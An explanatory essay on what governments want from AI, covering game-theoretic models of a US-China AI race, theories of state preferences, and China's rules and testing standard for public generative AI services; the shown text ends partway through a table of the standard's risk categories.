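# Political stability, growth, sovereignty and alliances as state priorities in AI

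## What do models of an AI race assume that governments want?

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) by funding research, buying advanced chips or denying them to rivals, writing rules for companies, and courting other countries as customers. A growing body of research examines whether the two strongest competitors, the United States and China, could agree to slow or limit the most advanced systems. Much of it uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The answers are only as reliable as the assumptions about what each side wants.

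The usual account in Washington is that governments want to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea of a race took hold there. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think such a race could end in defeat, in war, or in the loss of human control over AI. They also judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than AGI. If they are right, China's government either wants superintelligence less urgently than the U.S. government does or wants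 other things from AI, and a model that assigns both governments the same motives will be wrong about at least one of them.

Most formal models of an AI race assume that a government's payoff depends only on the risk of catastrophe and the advantage of leading in AI. Governments also want to stay in power, grow their economies, avoid dependence on foreign suppliers and keep their allies. It is an open question whether models should include these aims, and whether the aims make an agreement on advanced AI easier or harder to reach.

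### Payoffs and the four games

A payoff is the value a government places on an outcome, given what it and its rivals do. A state preference is a government's ranking of outcomes, not the policy it adopts to reach them. The distinction matters because governments with different preferences may adopt the same policy. One may build AI as fast as it can because it wants to dominate, and another only because it expects its rival to build that fast. Only the second would welcome a treaty, but their policies look the same from outside.

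No court or police force stands above states to enforce treaties, so states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Oye (1985) starts from this problem in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a classic application of game theory to world politics. States still cooperate sometimes, and Oye lists the structure of payoffs among the conditions that explain when.

The simplest way to study that structure is a game with two players and two choices. Suppose each government can either pause the development of advanced AI or race ahead with it. Their choices together produce four possible outcomes. If one government races while the other pauses, the one that races gets the temptation payoff and the one that pauses gets the sucker's payoff. Each gets the reward payoff if both pause and the punishment payoff if both race.

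The result depends on how a government ranks those four outcomes. In the tables below, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst for the government whose choices form the rows. The rival ranks its own outcomes in the same way.

In a prisoner's dilemma, temptation comes first, then reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government pauses** | 3 (reward) | 1 (sucker's payoff) |
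| **Government races** | 4 (temptation) | 2 (punishment) |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. Both sides therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 3. Many philosophers see this as a conflict between individual and group rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that the players need not be selfish, because people who rationally pursue any goals can fall into the same trap. This applies as much to a government that cares only about jobs as to one that cares only about power.

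If the government instead ranks joint restraint first and leading alone second, the result is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt.

| Assurance game | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government pauses** | 4 (reward) | 1 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Government races** | 3 (temptation) | 2 (punishment) |

This game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both governments pause and one in which both race. In either, neither government can gain by changing its choice alone. Both prefer the pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. How confident a government must be that its rival will pause depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. A government that pauses rather than races gains the difference between reward and temptation if its rival also pauses, and loses the difference between punishment and the sucker's payoff if its rival races. Pausing is the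 better choice when the probability that the rival pauses exceeds the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss.

If the government would sooner pause even beside a racing rival, the trust problem vanishes and the game is one of harmony.

| Harmony game | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government pauses** | 4 (reward) | 2 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Government races** | 3 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

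Bruns (2018) describes how changes in the way players rank outcomes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then into a game without conflict.

The ranking can also change in the opposite direction. In a deadlock both governments like racing together better than pausing together.

| Deadlock | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government pauses** | 2 (reward) | 1 (sucker's payoff) |
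| **Government races** | 4 (temptation) | 3 (punishment) |

Two governments that are racing may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would prefer that neither raced, or in a deadlock, where both prefer to race. An observer cannot tell which until someone proposes a treaty. Inspectors and penalties can make mutual restraint possible in a prisoner's dilemma, but governments in a deadlock do not want it.

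### First-mover benefit against shared risk

A model from RAND, an American policy research organization, shows how the two factors produce these games. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries with the same payoffs and information. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI.

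The country that develops AGI first receives A, which covers the benefits of developing AGI and using it. The other receives B, which covers the benefits of adopting a system that the first country built. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

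Two cautious countries can each expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that breaks away and accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtract one from the other and the temptation to break away comes to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoff order of an assurance game. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 2 before the cost of danger. Each country will then accelerate if c is 1, but if c is 3, each will hold back provided it trusts the other to do so.

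The algebra rules out two of the four games, harmony and deadlock. Harmony cannot arise because a country whose rival has already accelerated incurs c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. Two countries that accelerate together have the same even chance at the same A and B as two that hold back together, but they also incur c, so deadlock cannot arise either. A and B include the benefits of using AI, but the model assumes that neither country loses any of these benefits when both hold back, which a finance minister would find odd.

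Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model reduces the trade-offs to two key variables. They also note that real countries may have unequal payoffs and may read the same evidence differently, and that more than two actors take part. Finally, the model combines the gains from development, diffusion (the spread of existing AI through firms, public services and households) and adoption. On the last point, they cite evidence that the United States may care more about frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, and China more about widespread use.

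Their repeated version of the game goes some way beyond two factors. The countries now choose again in every round, AGI fails to appear in a given round with probability p, and until it appears each country earns an interim return on its investment. When countries commit to one strategy for the whole game, joint restraint is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

is smaller than the interim return from joint restraint minus the interim return from accelerating alone. The further off AGI is, the closer p comes to 1 and the more the interim returns matter. If joint acceleration paid much better in the meantime than joint restraint, a deadlock would become possible after all. Growth has entered the model at this point, though only as an unexplained number.

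Economic growth is more visible in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). In its basic game, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The rivalry in this game lowers growth, and neither country races in order to increase it.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

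Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's self-interest. Their two states can pause, which means halting temporarily to make safety as high as possible, or race. The expected payoff of state i against its rival j is

EUᵢ = P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

A state's safety level, s, is the chance that its system stays under control if that state wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure that comes from surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1. The winner's advantage, W, is between 0 and 1, and a state that loses safely receives 1 − W, which is nothing when W is 1. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured in the same units as the safe win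 and falls on both states no matter whose system escapes control.

Who wins also depends on the capability gap Δ, which is one state's lead over the other, and on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half at equal capability. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ), where s is the racer's value of 0.85.

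For a baseline, take equal capability, W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. Racing alone then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. Write P for a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does better to pause as well once

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1,

which comes to about 1.59. If the rival races, the state should still pause once

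C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1,

which comes to about 8.86. Between those two values lies an assurance game. The full payoffs at four levels of C show the game changing as the feared cost of catastrophe rises.

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Assurance game |
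| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony game |

The two assurance games in the table require very different levels of confidence in the rival. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is about 79 percent confident that its rival will too, while at C = 5 roughly 20 percent is enough. Harmony appears here, unlike in the RAND model, because the danger depends on who wins. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, and if catastrophe is bad enough, the state does better to keep that chance than to race.

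When one state has a capability lead of 0.2 and the other settings are unchanged, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.35, but the laggard keeps racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. A smaller prize makes restraint easier for both states. Between equals, cutting the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two baseline thresholds to about 0.81 and 5.91.

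The threshold of 1.59 seems low. A government reaches it by regarding the loss of control of a superintelligence as somewhat worse than winning safely is good, and anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put C much higher. Roussel and colleagues still think the room for a moratorium is limited at present, because governments act on how bad they perceive that loss to be. They argue that governments increasingly see it as serious, and point to opinion polls, warnings from scientists and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Those are signs of concern, but a government can easily sign a declaration, and its signature doesn't show whether its leader would put C at 1 or at 5.

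People may also respond to risk less smoothly than the formula requires. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves brought faster progress and a growing risk of a setback, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Unsafe play did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Across 338 participants, the most robust predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one, and falling behind also encouraged unsafe moves. The participants were individuals facing a private risk, and the findings about opponents come from exploratory analysis, so the results can't be applied directly to a cabinet's decisions. Still, they suggest that a rival's conduct may influence decision-makers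 more than the size of the risk does.

Roussel and colleagues write that a state's self-interest mainly concerns survival, prosperity or position in the international system. Their formula represents survival and position with the letters C and W, but includes prosperity only as part of the value of a safe win. Two equal states lose nothing by pausing together, so this formula cannot produce a deadlock between them either. Among the limitations, Roussel and colleagues mention "nested games" inside each country, which they leave for later work. An American governing party, for instance, tries to keep the presidency every four years and may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

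### Larger dangers, same two factors

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They accept, for the sake of argument, the premises of those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first. They argue that the same premises make the race ruinous. A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent about to fail would have reason to attack the project before it was complete. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own maker if the maker lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give a few people enormous power over everyone else in the winning country, which would endanger that country's democracy.

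Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, in which a state that understands the situation doesn't want to race if its rival holds back. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits their argument only if the column player's number comes first.) With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice whenever a state thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine, so they believe verification can work even if it is far from perfect.

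They concede that distrust can bring the race back. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States puts survival first and considers domination by China no better than extinction, it will build superintelligence. So they disagree with those who favor racing about how likely and how bad the dangers are, and how much a victory would be worth. Their argument still has only two factors. The threat to democracy comes closest to being a third, since it concerns a country's internal politics, but they treat it as one more disaster that could follow from winning.

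### What being ahead is worth

The advantage of leading can mean several things, including relative gains, which are measured against a rival's so that one side's improvement counts as the other's loss. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If both countries add ten units of capability, neither gains any security when ψ = 1, but each gains eight units when ψ = 0.2. For any positive ψ, a country that pauses alone loses security at once, while the danger of misaligned AI (systems whose goals depart from human intentions) lies in the future. The paper concludes that each side will choose less safety than would be best for both.

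Whether a government values shared progress depends on how much it cares about relative gains. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both profit from equal progress, because each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls by less as its rival's grows. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If that risk is low enough, two evenly matched firms earn more by racing than by keeping their capability in step with safety research, so the game is effectively a deadlock. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

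Deadlock is possible in that model because progress brings something besides a lead. For governments, progress could bring or put at risk at least four other things: political stability, growth, sovereignty and alliances. Governments may not want these things for their own sake. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), for example, suggests that nations may seek independence in AI because they expect it to improve their economies, competitive advantage and national power.

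Regime security means keeping the current rulers or political system in power, which is not the same as keeping the country safe. A government that pursues it will care about content control, the rules and technical measures that determine what an AI system may output to the public.

A government that aims for economic growth wants a larger national income, whether or not a rival's income grows faster. It can pursue this by building frontier models, spreading the use of existing ones, or both.

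Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run and govern its essential digital systems without depending on a foreign government or firm. A state can want this without wanting to lead the world in AI.

Alliance management means keeping partners aligned, supplied and reassured, including by granting or withholding technology. A government with this aim will judge an agreement with its rival partly by how the agreement affects its partners.

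## How can anyone tell what a government wants for its own sake?

A model of AI competition should include political stability, growth, sovereignty and alliances if governments will give something up for them. That is hard to establish from outside. A government that builds its own chip factories may value independence itself, or it may only expect a war that would cut off foreign chips.

### Why behaviour misleads

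Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, illustrates the difficulty with a company that wants protection from imports. The company prefers a quota, which caps the quantity of imports, to a tariff, which taxes them, and prefers either to no protection. The government likes free trade best, but it would grant a tariff rather than refuse the company, and it would refuse the company rather than grant a quota. The company therefore asks for a tariff and gets one. An observer who saw only the request and the reply would wrongly conclude that the company prefers tariffs to quotas and that the government prefers tariffs to free trade. The company asked for a tariff as a strategy, because it was the best outcome the government would agree to.

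Inferring a government's preferences from its behaviour can also be circular. An analyst might infer from American export controls that the United States wants to lead in AI, and then use that wish to explain the controls, which only repeats the observation. Some behaviour is also meant to deceive. German leaders made many offers of peace in the years before the Second World War, and a historian who took them as evidence of what Germany wanted would repeat the mistake British and French officials made at the time.

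Wanting something "for its own sake" is a matter of degree. Frieden's company wants the quota because it brings extra income, and it wants the income because it wants profit. Lake and Powell, who wrote the opening chapter of the same book, describe politics as boxes within boxes, where a strategy in one box can be a preference in the next. Economic planners may once have chosen digital sovereignty as a route to national wealth, while the diplomats who now negotiate for the same country treat it as a fixed instruction. To estimate the payoffs of an agreement on AI, an analyst only needs to know that a government will hold to an aim throughout the negotiation and give something up for it.

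Analysts can assume a government's preferences, infer them from its conduct, or deduce them from a theory about its circumstances. Two-factor models rely on assumption, which Frieden accepts in narrow situations such as a major crisis between nuclear powers, where it's reasonable to suppose that each side prefers victory without war to victory with war, and either to defeat. Ten years of decisions about data centres and chatbots would not resemble such a crisis, though the last weeks of a race to superintelligence might.

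Frieden prefers deduction. If unprofitable companies want more protection, an analyst can predict a company's view of tariffs from its accounts, without relying on what it tells the government. For AI, an analyst could predict how hard a country would fight for sovereignty from the share of its computing power that foreign companies supply, or how hard it would fight for content control from how much its rulers depend on controlling the news. But Frieden concedes that few real theories of national preferences exist. Even a good theory of what companies, agencies and voters want needs a second theory to explain how those preferences combine into one national ranking.

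### Leaders with two audiences

*Taking Preferences Seriously* (Moravcsik, 1997) traces national preferences to individuals and private groups. It treats the state as an institution that coalitions of these groups capture and recapture, with officials defining its preferences on behalf of whichever part of society they represent. In a dictatorship, that part may be a narrow class of bureaucrats or a single tyrant. Preferences can come from ideas about the nation and legitimate political order, from what groups gain or lose by trade, and from institutions that give some groups more influence than others. Governments therefore define security, sovereignty and wealth in different ways, and Moravcsik notes that they often knowingly give up some of each.

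According to Moravcsik, a government changes only its strategy when it raises military spending because a rival has done so, but a new ruling elite that raises spending to win territory brings new preferences. By the same standard, a Chinese advance in AI can change almost everything the US government does, but it can't change American preferences. An American election can change both.

Preferences also affect who prevails. Moravcsik argues that in the Boer War, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Chechnya, the weaker side did better than its resources would suggest because it cared more about the outcome. A count of chips and laboratories would not measure how much each government cares.

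Leaders have to pursue their aims at home and abroad at once. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement with each other, and each then needs the consent of people at home. A side's win-set is the set of agreements that would get this consent, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it also lets the other side push for more. A leader who can say that parliament might reject a deal often gets better terms.

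A leader's public position can be the opposite of what he wants, as Putnam's main example, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, shows. Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan pledged to pursue 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, acted reluctant to the end. Only his closest advisers suspected that he wanted the stimulus and was using foreign pressure to get it past the Finance Ministry, his coalition partners and the banks. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign officials to press Washington harder on oil imports, because they favoured a tougher energy policy than the president's political aides would accept.

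Putnam also identifies a danger he calls involuntary defection, in which a leader intends to keep a promise but cannot get it ratified at home. Better inspections of data centres would not prevent this, and it is missing from the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, where a government breaks its word only by choice.

### The realist objection

Realism, the school of international relations that puts the most weight on power, gives a reason not to look for further aims. Prominent realists include Kenneth Waltz, Joseph Grieco and John Mearsheimer, who invited Moravcsik to argue the opposite case in a series of public debates.

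Realists argue that each state must protect itself because nobody else will, and that a state that falls too far behind in power may lose everything else it values. Rulers therefore have to seek power first, whatever else they care about. Growth pays for armies and data centres, and a stable political system can keep money and people committed to a long contest. A country that makes its own chips need not fear an embargo, and allies contribute bases, factories and customers. On this view, stability, growth, sovereignty and alliances are all sources of power. A two-factor model already includes them in the advantage of leading, so adding them separately would count them twice.

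Waltz also objects to the method of studying aims. In passages that Moravcsik quotes, he argues that results in world politics seldom match anyone's intentions, so studying aims produces descriptions but no valid generalizations. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to lengthen the list of aims in AI, because an analyst with six aims to choose from can explain any policy after the event by picking the one that fits.

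Grieco looked for evidence in trade, where one might expect governments to care mainly about wealth. He studied how they carried out the rules on non-tariff barriers (obstacles to trade other than import taxes) that they had negotiated in the Tokyo Round of world trade talks. He concluded that governments held back because they worried that others would gain more than they did, not because they expected others to cheat. If governments worry about this in trade, they would probably worry about it at least as much with superintelligence.

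Realists can also question whether a government that invokes sovereignty wants it for its own sake. Surveying research on technology and state power, Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025), in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, write that in the AI race sovereignty "becomes both a goal and a justification". A government may use the word to defend a project it wants for military reasons.

In a later restatement, Moravcsik (2022) agrees that states live without a world government, must help themselves, and look for efficient means to their ends. He disagrees about what those ends are. In the 1997 article, he argues that Grieco never tested the obvious alternative explanation. The failures that Grieco attributed to relative gains involved government procurement, industrial standards and administrative protection, where specialists usually blame domestic groups with a lot to lose. Moravcsik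 found direct evidence of security concerns in only one minor case. He also notes that the United States has worried more about a few North Korean, Iraqi or Chinese nuclear weapons than about the larger arsenals of Britain, France and Israel. A theory based on power alone would predict the reverse.

Frieden finds a gap in the realist argument. If the international system forces states to seek power, then power is a strategy, and realists have not said what states want it for. Realists must also assume that the pressure is strong enough to make every state follow the same strategy, whatever its size, politics or location. Neither Frieden nor Moravcsik settles the matter, because Moravcsik is promoting a rival theory and Frieden regards the dispute over whether national differences or the international system matter more as still open.

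A narrower reply is enough to cast doubt on the two-factor model. The realist argument is about power in general, but the model includes only a lead in AI. Suppose a government wants growth only to make the country stronger, and expects most of that growth to come from spreading existing AI through factories and hospitals over twenty years. It could accept a pause on frontier models that left this spread alone but reject one that restricted it. Roussel and colleagues' formula for a moratorium has no term for that difference, because its winner's advantage goes only to whoever builds superintelligence.

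### Looking for a sacrifice

Most AI policies are consistent with both views. A subsidized chip factory serves growth, sovereignty and the country's lead in AI, so realists and their critics can both cite it as evidence. The informative cases are those where a government must give up some of its lead to protect another aim, or some of that aim to protect its lead.

Such cases can also show roughly how much a government values an aim. Suppose a censorship rule delays a country's best models by three months, and the government knowingly keeps it. That government values content control at least as much as getting those models three months sooner. If it suspends the rule when the delay reaches nine months, and nothing else has changed, then it values content control at somewhere between three and nine months of delay. This range is wide, but it is more informative than a speech about harmony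 or freedom.

The two-factor model gains support if governments regularly relax content rules, buy from foreign suppliers, turn down export revenue or override their allies when doing otherwise would slow work at the frontier. It loses support if they repeatedly and knowingly accept a significantly smaller lead to protect political stability, sovereignty, growth or alliances. The record could also be mixed, with governments protecting these aims when that reduces their lead only moderately, but dropping them when the rival gets close. In that case, a model would need to include these aims at the beginning of a race but might be able to leave them out at the end.

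A determined realist can explain away any result by arguing that stability and growth are only means to the lead in AI, since a government that has fallen can't lead in anything and a bankrupt one can't buy chips. The lead therefore has to be defined in advance, and a workable definition is how far a country's best models and computing capacity exceed its rival's over the next few years. A government that gives up some of that lead for a benefit decades away is acting against the two-factor model, even if it is seeking power in the long run.

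Frieden's warning about behaviour applies to sacrifices too. A government may accept a three-month delay because it believes it is two years ahead, or because it thinks it has already lost. It may also have misjudged how much it was giving up. To separate what a government wants from the situation it is in, researchers have to compare its choices when the rivalry was mild and when it was intense, or compare it with another government in a similar position. They can draw such comparisons from China's content rules, Europe's reliance on foreign cloud companies, American chip sales and disputes with allies.

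### What strategies, laws and budgets reveal

Clear conflicts between aims are rare, so analysts also use evidence that is easier to collect. National AI strategies are the most convenient, because most large countries publish one. *How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article by Antoine and Chalmers, compares the strategies of 56 countries. Antoine and Chalmers took each country's most recent flagship document from x.Machina, a database they co-founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores are based on the whole text rather than keyword counts, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different words.

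Antoine and Chalmers built two broader measures from the eight scores. The first compares language about ethics and regulation with language about growth and innovation. The second measures emphasis on delivery, which covers growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. They then grouped the countries by their full profiles and found four clusters.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
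|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, India, Japan, Estonia, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

The clusters don't match the familiar division into an American model based on innovation, a European one based on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. EU members are spread across all four clusters, and China's neighbours in the table include two countries not usually seen as following a Chinese model.

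The study's eight themes omit security, sovereignty, content control and alliances, which leaves a large gap in its evidence about preferences. China and Japan may look alike because the scoring leaves out the matters on which they differ most. The results also depend on the document chosen. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States, and they say that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map. A government's basic aims are unlikely to change with the document a researcher picks. Strategy texts show what a government wants to be seen to want, but it can write a paragraph about ethics without giving anything up. The Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance*, a research project on how AI policies spread, notes that countries differ considerably in how far they act on their broad ambitions.

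CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a May report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, uses a longer list of policy objectives: preventing harm to interests such as health and safety, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, industrial policy, managing AI's effects on the economy and society, and, under a single heading, national security and digital sovereignty. CERRE finds these objectives in all the jurisdictions it covers, which are China, the United States, the EU and a group of middle powers that includes Britain, Canada and Japan. The jurisdictions rank the objectives differently and make different trade-offs, and their rankings can change. China has given leadership in AI a high priority since 2017 and has now added diffusion, while the United States moved national security to the front with its 2025 Action Plan.

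Governments would rank the same aims differently if they had several preferences and weighed them differently, but also if they all wanted power and faced different obstacles. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether Moravcsik or the realists are right. CERRE's list also has no heading for the survival of the government itself, which few governments would name as a policy objective. Yet the report quotes Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023), which describes economic development and social stability as central to the survival of China's leadership. If Bradford is right, China's government pursues growth partly as a means to regime security at home as well as strength abroad.

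Amazon, Microsoft, the Indian technology company TCS and the telecoms regulator IBPT gave the CERRE project support or input, and Samsung also gave input. CERRE says it works independently and that these organizations are not responsible for the contents. Their involvement gives little reason to doubt such a broad list of objectives. It matters more for the report's advice that the EU should not try to build its own digital empire, since Amazon and Microsoft could lose European customers if it did.

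Binding law is better evidence of what a government wants than a strategy document, because companies have to obey it and some will object. But a law can still mislead readers about motives. The EU based its AI Act on its power to harmonize rules for the internal market, so someone who read only the legal basis would see the aim of easing trade between member states but little of the aim of protecting fundamental rights. The text of a law also doesn't show how much growth or technical progress its supporters expected to lose, or whether they considered this.

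Budgets reveal a government's priorities at the margin, because money spent on one aim can't be spent on another. They are less helpful when one project serves several aims, as most data centres do, and they leave out the costs that regulation imposes on companies. Enforcement shows which rules officials will spend time and political capital on. A lack of cases is ambiguous, because the regulator may be indifferent or short of staff, or companies may be so afraid of it that they never break the rule.

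### Whose preferences?

All this evidence comes from particular offices, and they often disagree. Putnam suggests treating "the state" as a plural noun. At the time of the Bonn summit, the German Chancellor's Office and Economics Ministry privately favoured a stimulus that the Finance Ministry and the central bank opposed, so there was no single German preference. Danger does not reliably unite a government either. Putnam cites research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises they studied.

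Authority over AI is especially scattered. France has no central body for governing it and has spread the task across existing ones, according to Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026). In the United States, California and New York have passed AI laws that conflict with the direction of federal policy, and companies lobby at both levels. Zhang and colleagues warn against seeing even China's AI policy only as control from the top, because entrepreneurs and investors adapt official aims as they carry them out.

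An estimate of what a country wants may describe only what one ministry wants, usually the one that publishes the most. The preferences that matter most for an AI agreement are those of whoever can block it, and that body may have published nothing. In 1930, for example, officials interpreted Japan's constitution as giving the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Anyone who had studied only Japan's diplomats would have missed this role.

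## What do China's rules on generative AI protect?

A Chinese company can build a chatbot for its own staff without asking the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Before it offers the same chatbot to the public, it usually has to show how the model handles questions about subversion, separatism and the country's image. The CAC's main instrument is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which bind companies, unlike a national AI strategy. The CAC issued the measures with six other national bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August.

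### Who needs permission

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content. They apply to organizations and individuals, including those that offer a model only through a programming interface that other companies build into their products. Article 2 excludes technology that does not serve the public, according to a Library of Congress summary (2023). A laboratory can therefore develop a model, and a factory can use one internally, without meeting these requirements.

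Article 4 limits what a generative AI service offered to the public may produce. *Generative AI Services Interim Measures*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, describes the central duty as keeping output in line with "socialist core values", an official list that includes prosperity, harmony and patriotism. Providers may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the national image, promotes separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also bans content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as false and harmful information. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property, privacy, reputation and health.

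Other articles contain ordinary consumer protections. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023), providers need a service agreement that sets out each side's rights and duties, and a way for users to complain. They must also respond promptly when people ask to see, correct or delete their personal information.

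Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC. The draft would have required an assessment from every public provider. In 2018 the CAC had used the same phrase for forums, microblogs, chat groups, live streams and other services through which people can address a wide audience or organize others to act. Chatbot conversations are private and have no such audience, but if ten million people ask a chatbot about the same protest, its answers may influence opinion as much as a newspaper's front page would. A chatbot can also help a user write a leaflet for the protest.

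Under this trigger, a mediocre chatbot with a large audience needs clearance, while a far more powerful model kept inside a laboratory does not. The trigger does not depend on how capable a model is, how much computing power went into it, or whether it could help someone make a weapon. A government worried mainly about catastrophe would probably have chosen a different trigger. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content.

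On paper the company only files information. In practice, the filing works as an approval that a public service needs before its launch.

### How a political rule becomes an engineering test

An engineer can't train a model on an instruction to uphold socialist core values, so TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, was given the job of turning it into something measurable. Its first attempt, TC260-003, appeared in early 2024 and set a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17, according to SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. A fuller national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

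The organizations that drafted the national standard include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as well as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, companies that are themselves tested under the standard. The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But its introduction ties it to the filing process for services that can influence public opinion, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator some other way.

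The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and sets a minimum amount of test material for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | No minimum | 20 |
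| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, privacy | No minimum | 20 |
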